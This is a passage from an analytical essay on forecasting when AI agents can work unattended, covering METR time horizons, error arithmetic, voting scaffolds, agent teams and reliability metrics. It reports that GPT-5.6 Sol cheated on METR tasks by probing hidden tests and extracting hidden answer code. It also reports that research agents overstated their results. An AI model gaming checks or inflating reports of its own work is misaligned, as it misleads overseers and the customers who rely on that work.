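At a 99% success rate, the two formulas differ by a factor of four. Ord's constant-risk model also gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with METR's 25. This gap could come from the logistic curve METR fitted to get its figure. Barry found that reasonable alternatives to that curve could raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, which would more than close the gap.

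Repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, on which GPT-5 should succeed about half the time. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks carried the same risk of failure per minute and each attempt were independent, GPT-5 would succeed six times out of six on at most one task in 15.

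Tasks of equal length must therefore differ considerably in difficulty for the agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the chance of success had depended only on task length and the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

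A version of Ord's idea can still hold if tasks differ in difficulty. Real tasks won't fall neatly into two kinds, but suppose that half of them suit GPT-5 and have a half-life of 22 hours, while the other half don't suit it and have a half-life of 35 minutes. The risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. Yet the average success rate is 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches METR's figures. In six attempts at each task of that second length, the agent would always succeed on 32% of tasks, always fail on 33%, and have mixed results on the rest. That is almost exactly METR's split into thirds, even though the two half-lives were chosen only to match the horizons.

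The mismatch rules out a single half-life for all of a model's tasks, but the risk of failure could still be constant within each task. A risk that falls during the task would produce the same averages. An agent might be most likely to go wrong near the start, say by misreading the instructions, and become less likely to fail the longer it stays on track. Barry tested the Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival times and which lets the risk rise or fall as a task goes on. It predicted unseen results about as well as METR's own curve. Drawn through GPT-5's two horizons, the Weibull curve has a falling risk and gives a 99% horizon of 14 seconds, while the imaginary mix of easy and hard tasks gives about a minute. Choosing between these explanations would require records of when in a task agents fail.

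*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two formulas on a different set of problems, Project Euler's mathematical puzzles, which people usually solve by writing programs. A constant-risk curve and METR's curve ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats METR's formula as a convenient description, not an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down. That seems right, and it is a reason to trust the formula much more between 50% and 80% success, where there are data, than at 99%.

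For a business, the more useful lesson may be that sorting tasks can raise reliability without a better model. In the imaginary mix, an office that hands over tasks at random gets 99% reliability only on tasks of up to one minute. If it could recognize the tasks that suit the agent and hand over only those, it would get 99% on tasks of up to 19 minutes. A company that has run the same few jobs through an agent hundreds of times can do some of this sorting from its own records, whereas METR's average includes tasks the company will never need.

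### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Most of the uncertainty in the horizons comes from the choice of tasks. Barry estimates that another equally reasonable selection could often double or halve a model's horizon. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and a few of its long tasks can strongly affect a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on five public tasks that involve optimizing machine learning code. Removing all 34 public tasks, including those five, lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate.

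Human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks METR lists as longest are disproportionately ones whose length it has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower those models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. Many of the task lengths in the November update are probably estimates as well, because those tasks are longer still and paying several engineers to spend weeks on each would be expensive.

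METR also acknowledges that its tasks are tidy, with complete instructions and a definite result that a program can check. The people it times are new to the material and take longer than someone who knows the project, so a "two-hour" task might take an experienced employee much less time. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. This is consistent with its finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed such tests.

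### When the agent cheats

Some agents pass the tests without doing the work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, some of Sol's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

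What METR does with these attempts changes the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures assumes that it couldn't have done those tasks honestly, which might be untrue, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have done all of them. Excluding them removes every attempt at several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five working years. METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. It concluded from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities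 in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of rival models.

The 11.3 hours from METR's standard method is the most relevant of the three numbers for deployment, in the sense that customers pay for working software and a program rigged to pass its tests is no use to them. That number depends on METR catching the cheats. Its staff use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. A company that relies on automatic tests alone would accept some of the rigged work as finished. METR adds that its prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a company might see more or less cheating than METR did.

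### The trend is sturdier than the hours

Even so, the growth rate holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), recalculated METR's results to account for uncertainty in human times, including failed human attempts, which METR ignores. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

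If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, then so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's stays the same. An error affects the doubling time only if that factor changes with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, which METR's public data can't confirm or rule out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and real progress has been faster than the chart suggests. Barry's point about overestimated long tasks would imply that progress has been slower.

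The 10% also covers only the human times. Replacing some of the tasks in January 2026 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so forecasters should treat the current estimate of 3.6 months as uncertain by at least that much.

METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase in a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the results. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. Elsewhere, difficulty rose steadily with length. The flexible version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one by every measure they tried.

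Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell inside the flat stretch. These models probably made less progress in that range than the chart suggests. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. But many office jobs, including most refunds, take a person 2 to 30 minutes. In that range a manager can learn very little from a job's length about whether an agent can do it, and the 5-minute pieces of a 20-minute job may not be much easier than the whole job. The extrapolation from the 80% horizon down to the 99% horizon also passes through the flat stretch for GPT-5, and ends there for the 40-hour agent.

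They also warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty may not stay steady beyond the old suite's 30-hour limit. If week-long tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons would shoot up with little real change in ability. If they turn out to be much harder, horizons would appear to stall. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. A doubling of the horizon therefore needn't represent the same improvement each time, so the straight line on METR's chart isn't enough to show that AI is improving exponentially. This matters less for forecasting deployment, because a business that wants an agent for eight-hour jobs can ask when the horizon at its required success rate will pass eight hours, even if the units vary in size.

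Performance on a company's own jobs still matters, however, and the critics' best evidence is about this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts in the style of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how agents perform inside the companies. The forecasts convert a model's score on an index of many benchmarks into an equivalent METR horizon. At 80% success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

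Some of the 33-fold gap is probably an artifact. The forecasts aren't METR's own measurements, and if OpenAI's figures count the time of employees who know the code, the same work would take METR's newcomers longer. Staff may also assign harder jobs as agents improve, which would hide some of the growth. But OpenAI's own results point in the same direction. It reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If even half of those reflect a real difference between tidy tasks and ordinary work, an agent with a 40-hour time horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about seven hours on ordinary work.

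## Planning, carrying out and correcting many steps

A job that takes a person a working day may take an agent several hundred steps. To finish it, the agent has to choose a workable plan, carry out each step correctly, and notice and fix its mistakes. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a forecaster who expects better agents has to say which ability will improve.

At the bookkeeping office, an agent might plan to reconcile an account by listing the invoices, matching each one to a payment, and investigating whatever is left over. If it plans to match by amount alone, it can pair the wrong documents when two invoices are for the same sum, however carefully it works. Carrying out the plan means reading a few hundred lines without skipping one or copying $1,540 as $1,450. That copying error would leave the account $90 out, and the agent would have to notice the gap,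 trace it to the right line and correct it there. Posting a $90 adjustment would be a quicker way to make the totals agree, but it would leave the error in place. Checking the totals won't reveal the mismatched invoices, because two swapped invoices for the same sum still balance.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose that a job has n steps, that the agent makes an error on a share e of them, and that it repairs a share f of its errors in time. If the plan is right with probability a, the chance of success is

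p = a × (1 − e(1 − f))^n

This assumes that errors strike independently and that one unrepaired error ruins the job, which is harsher than much office work. With a perfect plan and an error on 1% of steps, the formula gives:

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% |
| Agent repairs nine errors in ten | 90% | 37% |
| Majority vote of three on every step, independent errors | 97% | 74% |

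If the plan is right only nine times in ten, every figure in the table falls by a tenth, and the success rate cannot exceed 90%, however careful the agent is afterwards.

The office needed a 95% success rate to leave the $1,000 job unattended. Over 100 steps, that allows about one unrepaired error in 2,000 steps. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps would therefore have to repair about 95% of its errors, or 99.9% for the $50,000 job. It would also have to repair them before they do damage. Spotting a duplicate payment after the bank has sent it doesn't prevent the loss. A scaffold that holds all payments until the end of the job gives the agent more time to catch such errors, which raises f without any change to the model.

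Voting means running each step several times and keeping the answer that most of the attempts agree on. If each attempt has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, at least two of three attempts go wrong on only about 0.03% of steps. But the errors often aren't independent, because the attempts share a model, a prompt and any confusing features of the step. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but one step in a 100-step task is a badly laid out invoice that the model misreads in the same way 60% of the time, while the other steps go wrong 0.4% of the time. With one attempt per step, the whole task succeeds 27% of the time. Voting with three attempts per step raises this to 35%, but with 101 attempts it falls to 2%, because most of the attempts will almost always misread the invoice.

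### Following a plan for thousands of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this arithmetic around to ask how many steps an agent can manage. Without repairs, the answer for a success rate p is

n = ln(p)/ln(1 − e)

Under the half-life model, counted in steps instead of minutes, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. An agent that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. That improvement would raise the score on a test of short questions by less than one percentage point, even though the agent could complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

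One experiment measured execution alone by giving models the plan. Each model received a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when the models had to answer directly, without reasoning in writing first, even the best of the small and medium-sized ones tested had kept a flawless total in fewer than half of its runs by turn 15. The same models performed almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. They had difficulty keeping track of the total while doing both.

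Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on. The longer prompt might have caused this, or the models' own earlier mistakes might have. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by giving the models made-up histories with a chosen share of wrong answers. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, possibly because another wrong sum is the most likely continuation of a history full of them.

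Thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer, didn't have this problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations, or because these models don't see their old reasoning and work out each new turn afresh. Thinking also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Assuming a constant error rate, that is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5, one in 2,000 for Sonnet and one in 540 for Gemini. All three models are now more than a year old.

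Telling models to check themselves worked less well. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total before each addition, one model family improved at first but ran out of context window sooner. The thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks themselves.

Office work involves more varied steps than keeping a running total, and an agent's mistakes in it are harder to define. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled the pattern in which early mistakes lead to later ones. They made no controlled comparison, but their reading suggests that the pattern isn't limited to sums.

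### A million steps without an error

If mistakes in the history cause more mistakes, one remedy is to give the model no history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

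For each move, the scaffold kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability 1 − e and all its errors agree, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1/(1 + (e/(1 − e))^k)

The system solved the puzzle without error, although the model's error rate was around one in 1,000. Without voting, its chance of finishing was effectively zero. Requiring a lead of two votes would have raised that chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead only one or two votes larger.

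The scaffold also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format. This barely changed the average error rate, but it mattered because errors tended to fall on the same steps. With a more forgiving scaffold, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than they would have been if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues concluded that long or badly formatted answers signal that the model is confused, and that this confusion tends to cause errors on the same steps. Even with the stricter rule, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

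Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed in *LEAD* how much the result depended on the puzzle. They tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. Most moves were easy for the models, but on a few positions OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, as in the example of the badly laid out invoice. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles that take 143 moves and none that take 195.

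Pushkin and Abbé's remedy restores some of the context that Meyerson and colleagues removed. When the votes on a move disagree, the scaffold has the model play out eight moves at a time from both the current and previous positions, then counts votes for the current move across those sequences. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to go back and change it. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the 195-move puzzles. The method is used only when votes disagree, so it doesn't help when every vote is wrong in the same way. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different positions, so a scaffold that mixes models might catch some of the errors that a single model repeats.

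In both experiments the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so *a* was 100% by design. An ordinary program could solve either puzzle instantly. Meyerson and colleagues say it is still unknown whether important real problems can be divided this way and whether anyone can find the division. Processing a stack of similar invoices probably can be, but working out why a supplier's records and the office's own have come to differ over two years probably can't, because what to look at next depends on what the last document showed.

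### Recovery on ordinary tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on tasks closer to office work, with 23,392 runs across 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The average success rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The three best models still succeeded about 80% of the time on the longest tasks.

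The drop varied with the kind of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, software scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person most of an hour may take an agent four to eight tool calls, because the person spends most of that time reading, whereas a software task of the same length takes 15 to 25. Part of the software drop may come from the study's limit of 120,000 input tokens, at which it stopped any run. If that total counts the whole prompt again at each step, the refund agent described earlier would have reached the limit on its sixteenth step.

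Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict because confused agents stay confused, but this explanation doesn't fit the arithmetic. The constant-rate formula already treats the first error as fatal, so failing to recover can't make an agent do worse than the formula predicts. If errors cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs should be error-free. A faster fall has to mean that the steps in long tasks are harder or that the error rate rises during the task. The prediction also depends heavily on the assumed number of steps. For one model, Qwen3 30B, the predicted success rate is 33% on the assumption that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have four times as many steps as tasks of under five minutes. With six times as many, it would be 19%, which is below the 22% that the model achieved.

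Their evidence on recovery is more useful. They gave each agent a scratchpad where it could save notes, which the scaffold then showed it at every step. On tasks longer than half an hour the scratchpad made six of the ten models worse and helped none of them. Writing notes used up steps, and the growing pile of notes used up context. They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent suddenly starts calling tools in a disorganized way. The best models had the most: DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its longest runs, while most of the weaker models never did. Khanal and colleagues think that capable models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral, and suggest that a scaffold should respond by restarting the agent from its last good checkpoint. They haven't tested this. (Their detector looks for a sudden variety of tools, so it would miss an agent that repeats one useless call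 forever.)

### When a team helps

Developers can also divide a job among several agents, each with its own loop and its own context window, that pass messages to one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared lone agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In others they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. Every team had the same total computing budget as the lone agent. For five of the six sets of tasks, the change in success rate relative to a lone agent was:

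| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office workflows | −11% | +6% |
| Programming | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents because one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Using a team with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. Crafting an object in Minecraft can't be split this way, since each action depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the object in three turns. A team given a similar task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages about these subtasks.

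Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. If this holds, better models will make teams of agents less useful on today's tasks, and developers will have to keep moving the teams to harder ones. The pattern is only approximate, because their statistical model explains just 37% of the variation in results, and the programming tests used only 20 tasks per combination.

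A coordinator that checks the work seems to limit the damage from errors. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17-fold in teams of separate agents and about fourfold in teams with a coordinator. They used the agents' logs to estimate these figures, which measure the extra work that errors caused. But teams failed at whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as lone agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of programming agents, cites several studies in which the gains from adding agents level off or reverse because the agents duplicate one another's work and spend more effort on coordination. At the bookkeeping office, a team might well get through 50 suppliers' accounts faster than a single agent, but it would be less likely to help with one difficult account.

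### Two very large proofs

In September 2026 a team of agents completed a job far longer than any in these experiments. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Mathematicians had been working toward the same goal since 2024 in an effort that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started.

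The next month, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents did the work in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The agents exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Lean would have rejected a proof that repeated those errors, so the agents or the staff must have repaired or avoided them.

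Lean checks every step of a proof, down to the basic axioms of mathematics, as Bailey (2026) explains in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. People find this kind of checking very hard. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, submitted in 1993, contained an error, and the corrected version took months to verify.

With Lean checking the proofs, a team of agents can succeed even when most of its attempts fail. If an agent can prove an intermediate theorem in only one attempt out of ten, fifty independent attempts give a 99.5% chance of at least one valid proof, and Lean can identify it. At the bookkeeping office, fifty reconciliations of which five were right would be worth very little, because nobody would know which five. Lean would also reject 49 attempts that contained the same false step, whereas a majority vote would accept it.

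The checker also makes a team of agents easier to coordinate. Once Lean has verified a theorem, any other agent can build on it after reading only its statement. Much of the coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues measured comes from condensing what one agent knows into a message for another, and a checked theorem does this without losing anything important.

The agents also had a much larger budget. 智东西's *刚刚，Claude 11天验完费马大定理！清华姚班大牛带队，用AI拿下大结果* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that dozens of agents worked in parallel and produced about six billion tokens. That is roughly 460 tokens per line of the finished proof, far more than a line of code contains, so most of the output must have been reasoning or failed attempts. A business can afford that many failures only if recognizing them costs almost nothing.

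People did some of the planning. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, explains that the proof follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by three mathematicians, rather than the modern version that Buzzard had been formalizing. Neither project therefore tested whether agents could devise the overall strategy of a proof. Both did test lower-level planning, since dividing a published argument into 29,500 provable pieces requires a great deal of planning, and a textbook proof leaves many of those pieces unstated.

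Lean can't check a proof's quality beyond its correctness. 智东西 quotes complaints that 13 million lines is far from concise. The proof is more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics. Its length matters less than it would for a company's software, which other people have to maintain, because nobody needs to read the proof to trust it. But a person still has to confirm that the final statement and the definitions behind it express what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

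### Research without an answer key

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide what to try. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they hadn't seen. After spending thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

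Epoch AI could score this task by measuring how much each method gained, but the agents had no quick way to check each idea along the way. A proof checker can reject a bad step at once, whereas a research agent may have to run an experiment to find out that an idea was poor. Even then, a disappointing result may not show whether the idea or its execution was at fault. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. For a business, that may be worse than the low scores, because an agent that misjudges its own work will miss errors it needs to fix.

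In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected both results. Two rejections can't establish a failure rate, because even if experts would accept 77% of such work, there would be about a 5% chance of two rejections in a row. Having answered the questions themselves may also have made the researchers less open to a different approach. Still, the contrast between the completed engineering and the rejected conclusions suggests that the agents were better at carrying out research than at planning it or judging what they had found.

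### Whether skill carries over to work without a check

The rapid progress on software and proofs is a good guide to when agents will be ready for contracts, strategy and research if the skill models gain from training on verifiable tasks carries over to other work. If it doesn't, forecasts that rely on that progress are too early for much of the economy.

Those who expect these skills to carry over from programming to other work can point out that most jobs involve a lot of plain execution. An agent that has learned to keep track of its work, abandon a dead end and recheck a surprising figure can do the same with a legal brief as with a program. Sinha and colleagues' thinking models fit this view, since training that rewarded correct answers seems to have removed a general tendency to repeat mistakes. The engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' study fits it too. The newest models have also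 improved on work that is hard to grade automatically, such as the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects and METR's evaluation-design tasks.

Skeptics would reply that an agent learns whatever its training rewards. Training against tests teaches it to keep trying until it passes, which doesn't work when the agent can't tell that it has failed. Such training can also reward cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior on METR's tasks showed. A model whose answers have always been checked for it may not have learned to judge when an answer is good enough, which would explain why Epoch AI's agents overrated their work. The gains on freelance projects don't settle the matter, because developers can also train directly on such work by having people or other models grade it. If they did, the skill didn't carry over from verifiable tasks, and each new field would need its own graders, which are slower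 and more expensive than tests.

The evidence so far suggests that the optimists are right about agents' ability to execute tasks, but that the skeptics are right about their judgment. Better execution still brings some deployment forward, because many businesses would gladly have an agent do the engineering while a person decides what to build. However, a person still reviews the work in such deployments, and unattended work also requires judgment that people can rely on.

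A developer could directly test whether skill learned on verifiable tasks carries over to other work by giving a copy of a model further training on those tasks only, then setting both versions the same new jobs in fields such as law or research design. Experts would grade the results without knowing which version or person had produced each one. The skill would have carried over if the further training raised the experts' grades about as much as it raised scores on automatic tests, but not if only the test scores rose. An outside group could learn something from a larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' study, with perhaps 30 unpublished questions and judges who hadn't worked on them. Thirty rejections would put the acceptance rate below about 10%, while 15 acceptances would be strong evidence of transfer if the model's developer hadn't trained it on graded research.

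Progress on verifiable tasks will probably carry over in part to work that experts grade, and forecasters could use the degree of carry-over in their estimates. For example, if the time horizon on verifiable tasks doubles three times while the horizon on expert-graded work doubles once, a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's tasks would correspond to nearly 11 months on expert-graded work. A fourfold increase in the horizon would then take almost two years on expert-graded work, instead of about seven months.

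## Whether agents behave the same way twice and know when they have failed

Two agents with the same success rate can be worth very different amounts to a business. Suppose two agents each get half of an office's accounts right. The first always succeeds with domestic suppliers and always fails with foreign ones. The second has an even chance on every account. After a few weeks of checking, the office can let the first agent handle domestic suppliers unattended and leave foreign ones to the bookkeeper. It can't divide the second agent's work this way, because nothing about an account shows whether the agent will get it right.

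Researchers tell such agents apart by running each task k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

where each average is over all the tasks. For the specialist, both measures stay at 50% however large k is. For the coin-flipper, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%.

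If a program can check the work, as Lean did for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agent whose success on each attempt is a matter of chance is the better one. An office without such a program needs the agent to be right the first time and again next month, so pass^k is closer to measuring what it needs.

GPT-5 falls between the specialist and the coin-flipper. On tasks near its time horizon, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 is therefore about 33% and its pass@6 about 67%. The specialist would score 50% on both, and the coin-flipper 2% and 98%.

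The third of tasks with mixed results makes trial runs misleading. Suppose GPT-5 has an even chance of succeeding at each of those tasks, and a manager tries every task once and keeps the ones that succeed. A third of the kept tasks will come from the mixed group, so only 83% will succeed the next time. Keeping only tasks that succeed three times in a row raises this to 94%, still slightly below the success rate the bookkeeping office needed for its $1,000 job.

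### Twelve measures of reliability

The most thorough study of these differences is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. It takes its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have long treated reliability as more than good average performance. It divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

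| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combination of the two (the Brier score) |
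| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules of the job, and how severe its violations are |

For outcome consistency, they run each task five times and record p̂, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is

(2p̂ − 1)²

which is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 for an even split. A task that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. So does a task that fails four times out of five, because the metric ignores which outcome is the common one. Robustness is simpler: the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, with a cap at 1.

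Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. If the jobs on which an agent reports 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level, it scores 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* page calls this AUROC, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5. The Brier score rewards both qualities:

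1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic behavior by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation and reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. In addition to the five ordinary runs, they tested the agents with each instruction reworded in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations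 of a real customer. They also made some tool calls fail, renamed data fields, and changed date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and had GPT-4o check the record for broken rules.

### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, has an average accuracy of 17% and a reliability score of 0.69, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, has 80% and 0.85. The highest reliability score of any model is 0.87.

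Most of the progress was on the airline tasks. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 0.81 on them, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 four months later. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior is easier at a customer service desk with a fixed set of tools than on the open web.

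Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows the same divide, with an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. Outcome consistency is easier to interpret as the chance that two runs of the same task end differently, which is 5(1 − C)/8 for an agent that scores C over five runs. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, so two runs disagree on a quarter of the questions. It answers 63% of them correctly on one attempt, but only about 50% correctly twice in a row. On the airline tasks, two runs disagree about 11% of the time, which is how often two passengers making the same request would get different results.

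When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. When GPT-5.5 repeated a GAIA question, its time, cost and number of actions each typically varied by about half of their average. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, possibly because larger models can approach a problem in more ways.

Most agents coped well with failed tool calls and changed data formats, but the test of failed calls was mild. The researchers' software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. With those settings, only about one call in 48 would reach the agent as a failure. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its GAIA accuracy when the questions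 were phrased casually, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%.

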